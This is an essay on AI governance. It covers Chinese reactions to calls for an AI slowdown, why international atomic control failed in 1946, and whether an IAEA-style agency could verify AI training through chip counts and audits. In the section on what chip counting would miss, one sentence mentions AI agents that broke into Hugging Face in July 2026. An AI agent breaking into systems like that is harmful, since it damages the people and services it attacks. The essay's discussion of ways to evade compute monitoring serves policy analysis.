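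In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry treated Amodei's essay almost as American policy and called it proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator and one of three Chinese experts Stan quotes, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Of the three, Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, came closest to describing how a warning can lead to a race. He argued that once people say AI will settle national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

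China Daily, another state newspaper, saw a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Altman and Musk to hold back China, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared their proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before drawing up the guest list (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who said that Amodei and his opponents in Washington both wanted to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. The American companies' pauses that summer are some evidence against his prediction.

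State media would probably have criticized any proposal from an American chief executive, but the Chinese critics had a basis for their main charge because Amodei had put the export controls and the appeal for cooperation in the same essay. The Soviet Union had similarly suspected the Baruch Plan of protecting an American advantage.

Chinese officials do not reject the danger itself. On 14 September, the day the Foreign Ministry criticised Amodei, China released an updated AI safety framework. It warned of "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI, and of technology that might evolve beyond human anticipation and control (The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). Amodei had given the same reason for slowing down.

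Belfield advises checking on the rival, and here the evidence is mixed. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, writes that Americans pursue superintelligence almost as a religious quest, while China puts specialised AI to practical use. Huang Ping, a scholar in Hong Kong, thinks China should aim to keep pace with the United States in the most urgent areas rather than to crush it (Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*). Both describe a country that competes hard but isn't racing towards superintelligence. Neither speaks for the government, though, and Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so a Chinese company could change its aim quickly.

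### The case against race talk and the case for leading

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that describing AI development as a race does harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes governments fearful and discourages them from cooperating. They added that if such talk led to an actual race, developers would have a reason to neglect safety, the risk of conflict would rise, and a winner would hold too much power.

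Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and names the Manhattan Project comparison as one of the nuclear analogies that mislead policymakers. The Manhattan Project put speed ahead of almost everything else, so it is a poor model for gaining time. The CISAC essay criticises the extinction statement for relying on an early Cold War picture of sudden annihilation. Such all-or-nothing thinking also encourages governments to see AI as something one side either has or lacks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this was true of the bomb but not of AI, whose strategic value grows by degrees. If that is right, a country a few months behind in AI is at much less of a disadvantage than a country without a bomb.

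The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* that people find the nuclear comparison comforting because they know that governments managed the arms race and the West won the Cold War. Someone who calls AI the next Manhattan Project may therefore expect another victory, without considering that this race could end differently.

People who defend the warnings, or the race, can reply that competition came first. China announced in July 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, seven months before the extinction statement. This is a good defence of the public letters, but a weaker one of the earlier warnings that helped create OpenAI.

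Silence also carried risks. After Joliot-Curie's group published in 1939, American physicists gradually stopped publishing on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from American journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. AI companies could hardly hide their progress for long while selling products based on it to the public. The Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* goes further and argues that people all over the world are advancing the technology, so American laboratories must keep working just to understand what is coming.

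Some strategists think leading is safer. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the countries that lead can shape the rules, and that democracies can do so because they have a large advantage in computing power. A leader with a comfortable margin can also stop to fix a fault without losing its lead. But the argument works only if the leader uses its margin for safety, and every rival can make the same argument for itself. The leader also has to know it is ahead, and in 1960 the United States did not know that it had a big lead in missiles.

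The trade-off between safety and staying ahead may be smaller than both sides suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules that advocates propose would reduce the American lead by only 1 or 2 per cent. It adds that most people who favour a pause want China to pause as well. The estimate is rough and does not cover a long halt by the United States alone, which hardly anyone proposes.

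### Naming a danger or a prize

A rough test for telling the two apart is whether someone in the rival capital could sign the statement. Chinese professors signed the extinction statement, which warns of a danger to everyone. Nobody in Beijing could sign Anthropic's claim that democracies must lead, or Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" mentions only the reward for winning and no danger.

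Many warnings about AI's danger also draw attention to its power. Nine governments own nuclear weapons and several others have tried to get them, so the extinction statement's comparison with nuclear war can suggest that AI is worth having. Predictions that AI will soon do the work of millions of researchers have the same problem. Chan and colleagues needed their prediction to explain the danger, but an ambitious official could see it as a reason to pursue AI.

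In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, warnings would matter if they changed *e*, which is how much a team minds losing. Common Dreams quotes Arthur Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which implies an *e* below 1. Warning that the other side's AI would be a catastrophe raises *e*, while warning that a careless winner would die with everyone else makes losing look better by comparison, but only to people who believe it.

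The model cannot show that real governments respond to words in this way, and direct evidence is scarce. In 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 4,000 English-language articles on AI. They found that the number of articles describing AI as a competition had grown, but their share of all articles on AI had shrunk. The study did not measure whether this language affected what governments did.

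The historical cases suggest that the wording of a warning has limited effect. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi described the hydrogen bomb as an evil that threatened everyone and proposed a pledge not to build it, which any country could join. Truman still decided in seven minutes to go ahead. He wanted to know what the Russians could do, and different wording would not have changed the answer.

China's reaction in September 2026 is the closest thing to a test for AI. On the same day, Beijing published a warning about AI that improves itself and denounced an American who had given the same warning. The most likely reason is that he also asked for tighter export controls, which would have hurt China however he phrased the request, but it may have been his nationality, his company or the language about a Chinese lead. Campaigners who want to be heard in Beijing would therefore do better to publish their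 safety proposals separately from any plan to keep China behind. This would remove one reason for Chinese officials to reject the proposals, though they could still refuse for others.

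## Why did international atomic control fail?

The scientists' movement placed its hopes in a plan that the State Department published on 28 March 1946. Secretary of State James Byrnes had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the committee gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large government agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others nuclear physics and drafted most of the text. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, describes how the consultants began by looking for a workable system of inspection and came to agree that inspection alone would never work.

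### Why inspection would not be enough

After Hiroshima, the obvious idea was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check, while leaving each country free to develop atomic energy for other purposes. One technical difficulty was that peaceful and military programmes use the same materials and much the same plants until late in the process. Inspectors would find little that was illegal in itself, so they would have to work out what the owners meant to do with their materials and plants.

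The work would also be enormous and unpleasant. A single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists, engineers and probably students worked, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. Few good scientists would want the job. An agency that only policed others would soon know less than they did, and its inspectors could not look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. But the consultants' main objection was political. As long as countries competed in the same dangerous work, each would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too. Even the most skilled inspectors could not cope with that pressure.

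### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from national governments. They called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small changes, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium 235 (the rare form of uranium that works in a bomb), and building the weapon. An international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Its scientists would then know at least as much as anyone who tried to evade control.

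Governments, companies and universities could do the rest, mostly under licence. They could use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, build power stations that burned fuel leased from the Authority. Making this fuel would also generate power, so the Authority would run about half of any large atomic power industry.

The plan depended on controlling uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants thought rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, so the search for illegal mines would be manageable. But *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than experts had believed, and controlling the mines was no longer workable. The plan would therefore have lost one of its foundations after about ten years, even if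 every government had accepted it.

### How much warning?

Under the consultants' plan, only the Authority could run uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors that made plutonium. Any such facility run by anyone else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to establish what it was for, as they would under a simple ban on bombs. The consultants admitted that a government might hide one of these facilities, but thought a whole secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too big to conceal. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might ask the International Court to request access.

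A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The Authority could not defend them, and the consultants expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, other countries would have similar plants on theirs. This meant building plants like Oak Ridge and Hanford in countries that had none. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States would lose its lead, and several countries would have the means to start making bombs.

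The consultants wanted any warning to come early enough for other countries to act, alone or together. They estimated that a country that diverted fuel from a licensed power station might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. A country that seized one of the Authority's own plants could probably move faster, because those plants could make material fit for a bomb.

The estimate of two or three years relied on "denaturing" the fuel. The Authority would mix it with another form of the same element, making it unsuitable as an explosive but still usable as a fuel. Chemical methods cannot separate two forms of one element, so the process would be hard to reverse. Barnard and colleagues wrote that nobody could make an effective bomb from denatured material by any method then known without first removing the added substance. Removing it would take complex plants and considerable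 skill, but they acknowledged that new discoveries might make denatured material more dangerous.

Other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical. So did General Groves, although he had sat on Acheson's committee and signed the letter that recommended the report. On 9 April the Department of State (1946) announced that Groves had called together leading scientists from the Manhattan Project to discuss it. The New York Times's headline the next day was "Denaturing Guard on Atom Not Sure". In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the most detailed study of the episode for people working on AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that the kind of denaturing the plan needed is not technically possible, and that the planners could plausibly have foreseen this. Removing the denaturant from uranium is the same kind of work as enriching natural uranium, so a country that could do one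 could do the other.

This flaw was serious because, without denaturing, the power stations would have moved from the safe list to the dangerous one. The Authority would then have had to run nearly all atomic power itself or rely on the inspection that the consultants had rejected.

### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States at the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch had the power to shape American policy and refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy. Truman soon regretted the appointment. The scientists were unhappy with it but had no effective response.

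The Baruch Plan, which Baruch presented in June, kept the Atomic Development Authority but changed three things. First, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the permanent members' veto over atomic matters in the UN Security Council. The consultants had relied mainly on early warning of violations and left the response to governments. Second, he insisted on a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable. The Americans would begin to destroy their bombs only after the controls were in place. Third, he left the mining and refining of uranium to private industry, which weakened the Authority where the consultants had most wanted it to be strong.

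Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order and put disarmament first. All countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would set its own legal penalties for violations. The Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would oversee two UN committees, one to exchange scientific information and one to see that countries kept the treaty. Only the United States had bombs, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. According to the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe follow, Soviet leaders did not expect the Americans to accept the plan, but wanted propaganda and perhaps information about the American programme.

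By then the Truman administration had also stopped expecting an agreement and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would get the blame for the failure. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which observers understood as a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks.

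### Did Baruch spoil the plan?

The explanation most favourable to the scientists is that Baruch ruined a plan that might have worked. Soviet behaviour partly supports this. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and Soviet diplomats had insisted from the start that the atomic commission report to the Security Council, where they had a veto, rather than the General Assembly. Baruch was asking them to give up their main protection against being outvoted.

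Baruch could have dropped his demand to abolish the veto without giving up much. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace all pointed out that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

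Removing Baruch's changes would probably not have saved the plan, though. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, but gives no evidence. Most of the Soviet objections that historians have recorded also apply to that earlier report. It would have sent foreign geologists and engineers into the Soviet Union, under an agency that Soviet officials expected the Americans to control. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, noted in 1946 that any such organisation would be "in reality, probably… American".

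### The American lead

In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, concentrated on the order of the steps, asking why the United States could go on making atomic bombs for most of the transition to international control. Wallace, who had a similar objection, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research. Both were valuable because the Americans knew nothing about them, and Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked out after the first stage with the information and all its bombs.

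Much of this imbalance was already in the scientists' favourite plan. Barnard and colleagues also wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials. They wrote that the early disclosures of theory would not essentially alter American superiority, and they left most of the timetable to later negotiations. In the covering letter, Acheson's committee stressed that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority began work. The committee estimated that the information needed for the first discussions might save a well-equipped country at most one year out of five.

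These assurances helped make the plan acceptable in Washington but gave Moscow reason to distrust it. The consultants intended the American lead to disappear eventually, but for several years the Soviet Union would have had to trust a rival that was still making atomic bombs.

The American lead in atomic weapons was smaller than either side's public statements suggested. In January 1946 American planners assumed a supply of 196 bombs when they drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The early stages of an agreement might have revealed how few it had, so the Americans also had something to lose from openness.

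### Stalin's decision

Even a fairer timetable might have failed, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own. For the Soviet side, Zaidi and Dafoe rely on historians such as David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok, and Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko. These historians agree that Stalin was fully committed to the bomb after August 1945 and unlikely to accept any form of international control. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he thought he could catch up with the Americans or make up the difference with conventional forces. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country and saw scientific exchange as a way to get information out of the United States.

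Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The recollection is late, and Gromyko had helped to reject the American plan, but his account fits what Stalin did. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The American lead was one of the main reasons Stalin wanted a bomb, so it is hard to separate that lead from his determination as explanations for the failure.

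Each side also had good military reasons to fear the openness that control required. The United States could not trust an agreement unless it knew where Soviet atomic plants were, and the Soviet Union could not reveal this without showing American bombers what to attack. The danger was real, because American planners were short of targets and some generals favoured a preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

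Stalin's determination is the best-supported explanation, and it would probably have been enough on its own. The record cannot show how he would have answered an offer of early American disarmament, because nobody made him one. Oppenheimer took a similar view in 1948, writing that Soviet non-cooperation was a most essential part of the answer, but that Americans still had to ask why they had failed in something so important to them. He thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly, at the highest level, before taking the matter to the UN. He had little hope left by then. In 1947 he had asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

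### Secrecy and spies

Secrecy did its greatest damage inside the American government. Groves, who predicted a long American monopoly, knew more about the bomb than almost anyone he argued with, and he used this to win arguments. In 1944 and 1945 Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard all thought the Soviet Union could find enough uranium and build a bomb fairly soon, but security rules kept them from making their case. Groves was also secretly trying to buy up the world's best uranium ore, so his opponents could not examine one of the main grounds for his confidence. Truman accepted Groves's prediction, which gave him less reason to make concessions for the sake of control.

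The secrecy was also inconsistent. On 12 August 1945 the government published an account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves supported publication to justify the project's cost and to set a limit on what people could say about it. The Soviet secret police had the book translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves removed a mention of an unexpected problem with the Hanford reactors from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission. Szilard and Lilienthal usually opposed secrecy, but they complained that the book gave too much away, because doing so helped them discredit the Army's management.

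Espionage is a weaker explanation. The spy scandal of February 1946 made Americans less willing to cooperate and helped advocates of military control. But historians disagree about how much it changed policy towards the Soviet Union, and disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran were destroying trust anyway. Spying also helped the Soviet programme, but Stalin's decision to build a bomb did not depend on it.

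### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy in Washington would have produced an agreement. They think an agreement would have required a much bigger change, such as equal military power on both sides or a Soviet Union willing to accept second place. They cite Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

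Zaidi and Dafoe are impressed by how far the idea got. Before 1945 hardly anyone would have taken seriously a world agency that owned or managed dangerous atomic plants inside the great powers, and by June 1946 the United States was officially proposing one. They attribute this progress to the shock of the bomb, the recent war, the new international institutions and the scientists' prestige. Much of the support was shallow, however. Some officials backed control because it was popular, or because it kept atomic policy in their own department, and they dropped it when circumstances changed. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office. Secretary of War Stimson, for example, put his boldest proposal to the cabinet in September 1945, just before he retired. Such officials have little to lose, but they will have left office by the time negotiations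 start.

Public opinion had a strong influence, but it was mixed. In October 1945, 17 per cent of Americans supported control through the UN Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. People evidently liked the promise far more than the international control that might have made it credible. Politicians watched such figures closely, and in September 1946 Baruch worried about even small shifts in support for his plan. Zaidi and Dafoe advise campaigners to seek public support, but they show that officials such as Groves were also good at this.

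Zaidi and Dafoe give scientists much of the credit for the plan itself, since nobody else could have worked out the details. But the scientists had little influence once the decision moved to Truman's inner circle. George Kennan, a State Department expert on the Soviet Union, met some of them in August 1946 and called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". This was unfair to people who had just helped to beat the War Department in Congress, but that fight had distracted them. The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 scientists put far more energy and thought into civilian control at home than into examining the American plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe want technical experts to have a central role in drafting such plans and to learn more about politics. That is sensible advice, but the mistake about denaturing shows that the plan also needed more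 technical criticism before Washington adopted it.

Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on how people made decisions than on the failure of the talks, because this is a single case and one large shock could have changed the outcome. They also know much less about Soviet policy than about American policy, because historians have written less about it. They warn that no historical episode is a clean analogy for AI.

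The clearest lesson for AI is that a rival will probably reject an agreement that makes it reveal its secrets first and lets the leader keep its advantage until the last stage. Anyone drafting an AI agreement should therefore consider what each side would be left with if the agreement broke down at each stage.

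## Would an “IAEA for AI” work?

In 1957, eleven years after the American proposal for an Atomic Development Authority, governments founded a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. It helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it runs no mines, enrichment plants or power stations. People who call for an “IAEA for AI” usually have the checking in mind, but they disagree about what an agency should check and what powers it should have.

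### What the IAEA does

The IAEA grew out of a bargain President Eisenhower offered the United Nations in his 1953 “Atoms for Peace” speech. Countries would get help with nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. The agency's statute therefore gives it two duties, which *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) summarises as promoting nuclear energy for peace, health and prosperity, and ensuring as far as possible that nuclear energy is not used for military purposes.

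The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made IAEA inspections compulsory for most of the world. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, inspection and monitoring) on all their nuclear material. The five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb by 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise only to negotiate about disarmament. They voluntarily open some civilian plants to inspectors, but not their weapons plants. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003.

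Safeguards work much like an audit. A plant reports how much material it held at the start of a period, what came in, what went out and what it holds now. Inspectors then work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors weigh and sample the nuclear material, and use seals and cameras between visits. If the gap between the recorded and measured amounts is well above the measurement error, either the records are wrong or material is missing. The IAEA measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb after manufacturing losses. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms; the Nagasaki bomb contained about six. The agency aims to detect within about a month if a country diverts that much separated plutonium.

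Accounting alone did not expose Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while running the programme at sites it had not declared, and inspectors learned how big it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. Since then, many countries have given the IAEA wider access, and the agency has used more kinds of evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare three streams of information: what a country reports, what inspectors collect, and other sources, from news and scientific papers to tips from other governments. A government that wants to cheat has to keep all three consistent. The analysts reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year.

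When the agency finds a violation, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency itself can't impose sanctions, seize material or force its way into a site. In 1992 its analysis of samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

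The Non-Proliferation Treaty also allows a country to enrich uranium under inspection and legally come quite close to having a bomb, which the 1946 plan would have ruled out. The IAEA reports to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers still has the veto that Bernard Baruch wanted to abolish. Governments could accept the agency because it required much less of them than he and the consultants had.

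### What people want from an agency

The first prominent calls for an AI agency came in the spring of 2023. In April Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed in The Economist a neutral, non-profit international agency that would look for political and technical ways to make AI safe, which sounds more like a research institute than an inspectorate. In May three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would cover only projects above some level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies release their systems, but would leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

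In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only the member states could create one. So far they have shown little interest. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, points out that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, did not mention an agency. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, had himself argued for an international AI agency in 2021, but he found no political appetite for anything nearly as elaborate as the IAEA.

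Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the IAEA too, but he also wants a “CERN for AI”, named after the European physics laboratory, where researchers would work together on the last years of research on human-level AI. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) connects this idea with the “island” proposed by Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's institute for testing AI models. The island would be a joint laboratory in a highly secure facility that did all the world's research on superintelligence, and such research would be illegal everywhere else. Because it would have a monopoly on dangerous work, the island has more in common with the Atomic Development Authority than with the IAEA.

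Other proposals would restrict who may train powerful AI. Haydn Belfield has suggested an arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only countries with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips. A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which Minval published in Russian, calls this a non-proliferation regime for AI. Halting large training runs or banning superintelligence would require even more, because the agency would have to establish that nobody anywhere was secretly continuing the work.

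The label “IAEA for AI” hides these differences. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts eight jobs that an international body could do into four institutions. One would assess the evidence on risks, another would set standards and perhaps inspect, a third would give more countries access to advanced AI, and the last would be a joint laboratory for safety research. Each has a weakness. For example, governments may politicise the assessments, and sharing advanced AI may spread dangerous models. Ho and colleagues are particularly cautious about inspection, because countries will find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

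The comparison with the IAEA matters for proposals that rely on inspection, which requires something inspectors can count. An agency that only assessed evidence would hardly need the IAEA as a model.

### Counting chips instead of plutonium

A trained AI model is a file, so most proposals start with compute, the computing power that goes into training it. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have applied. The number of chips it needs is

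chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Over ninety days, each chip would do roughly 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw something like 45 megawatts, as much as more than 30,000 American homes. An operation of that size would be hard to hide from a satellite or a power company.

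An agency could use the same calculation to estimate how much warning it would have. The run takes 2.9 million chip-days, so a country with 5,000 hidden chips would need about 19 months to finish it. Inspectors would have more than a year to find the chips, much longer than the month the IAEA allows itself for plutonium.

But AI developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, while a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1945. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the 32,000-chip run with 10,700 chips after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three. After one year, the country with 5,000 hidden chips would need about six months for the run instead of 19. Newer chips also do more operations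 per second, so even fewer would be needed.

If the trend lasted ten years, a single H100 would be enough. It may well not last that long, and a treaty that restricted research would probably slow it down. Still, the calculation is a serious problem for Hogarth's island, which Wasil thinks might have 10, 30 or 50 years to work out how to build superintelligence safely. A limit written into a treaty would soon permit systems that the negotiators meant to prevent. The agency would therefore need authority to lower the limit without a new treaty, which governments are reluctant to grant.

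### What a count of chips would miss

This kind of accounting can reveal the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium because the stock is 8 kilograms short, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original and all the chips are still there. A developer can also give the weights away. Gibbons quotes two experts who see “no comparable analog” in the world of nuclear weapons to the public release of such a powerful technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that people can then cheaply remove a model's built-in safeguards by training it a little more on dangerous data.

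Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The large model's training shows up in an agency's records, but the smaller model may need only a fraction of the computing and still gain much of the larger one's ability. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this with American models.

The chips do not have to be in one building either. A developer could spread the run over thirty sites with about a thousand chips each. Slow connections between sites waste some computing power, but engineers have been reducing this loss. An agency that inspected only very large data centres would miss such a run unless it also knew who had bought the chips.

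Finally, a limit on training does not restrict how people use a model afterwards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were already trained. An intelligence explosion would also depend on running AI systems to do research, so an agency trying to prevent one would have to monitor what data centres are used for as well as how many chips they contain.

### Can inspectors control software?

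Afina and Lewis raised the technical objection early, arguing in an article for Chatham House that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and routine inspections can detect tiny traces of them. AI is essentially software with countless uses, and they thought it difficult if not impossible to contain, especially once developers publish their models.

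In AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, but smugglers have already brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese manufacturers will probably learn to make their own. They also argue that controlling the most advanced chips will not achieve much if free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies.

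Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* compares the nine countries that have nuclear weapons with the two companies on which advanced chips depend. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. The agency he envisions would know where the biggest data centres are, check that chips and model weights do not leave them unnoticed, and audit the AI systems there against agreed safety standards.

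Brundage is right about today's supply chain. But American export controls rely on the same bottleneck, which gives China a strong reason to find a way around it. A lasting agreement would therefore have to cover Chinese chip factories too. An agency would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought or smuggled. The IAEA had the same difficulty with North Korea, whose first declaration of its plutonium was false.

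Mauricio Baker has given the most developed reply. In a 2023 study comparing AI verification with nuclear arms control, he concluded that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of checking large AI projects could be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome. That preparation would require engineers to develop affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing a company's secrets. Governments would also have to set up a partial system early, so that they could close its gaps quickly if they ever agreed to.

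In 2025 Baker and several colleagues described six largely independent ways to check an agreement. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once, which is the principle behind the IAEA's three streams of information. Baker and his colleagues acknowledged that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not been tested against a determined attempt to defeat it. They also limited their study to projects with thousands of advanced chips, so it does not resolve Horowitz and Kahn's point about smaller models.

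AI Frontiers has since published a proposal for the United States and China to skip the futuristic technology and give auditors comprehensive access to their big AI companies. These audits could start much sooner, but they would expose some of each country's most valuable secrets to its rival's auditors. Fear of such exposure was one reason the 1946 talks failed.

### Which IAEA tools could work now

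Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools, without taking a side on whether the world needs an AI agency. She rated the counterparts by how technically difficult they would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would support them and how long they would take.

She considers a database the most feasible option. An IAEA system searches the web for articles, trade announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity, sorts them by country and facility, and updates twice a day. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it. Independent researchers could build something similar for AI without anyone's permission, using model releases, patents and chip shipments.

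Some countries voluntarily tell the IAEA more than they must, for instance about exports of uranium ore. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe what a new model can do and how the company tested it. They could add incidents, known cases of misuse and detailed test results. Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation would encourage them to do so.

She rates a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre as the least feasible of the three, because companies would submit it only if a central body had the power to demand it. Such an inventory is also the closest to real safeguards. Researchers can therefore copy the IAEA's information gathering, but compelling disclosure requires an agreement that governments have not reached. A public database would be unlikely to reveal a training run that a company and its government both wanted to hide.

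### Peaceful uses and private companies

Klyman and Piliero object that AI has no line between civil and military use. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors know what to look for. But the same AI model that helps chemists find drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

They are right about AI, but the line between peaceful and military nuclear work is less sharp than they suggest, as the consultants of 1946 recognised. Iran enriched uranium for years while insisting that its purpose was peaceful. An AI agency could avoid judging purposes by requiring developers of any model above a certain size to test whether it helps people make weapons or attack computer networks, much as OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023.

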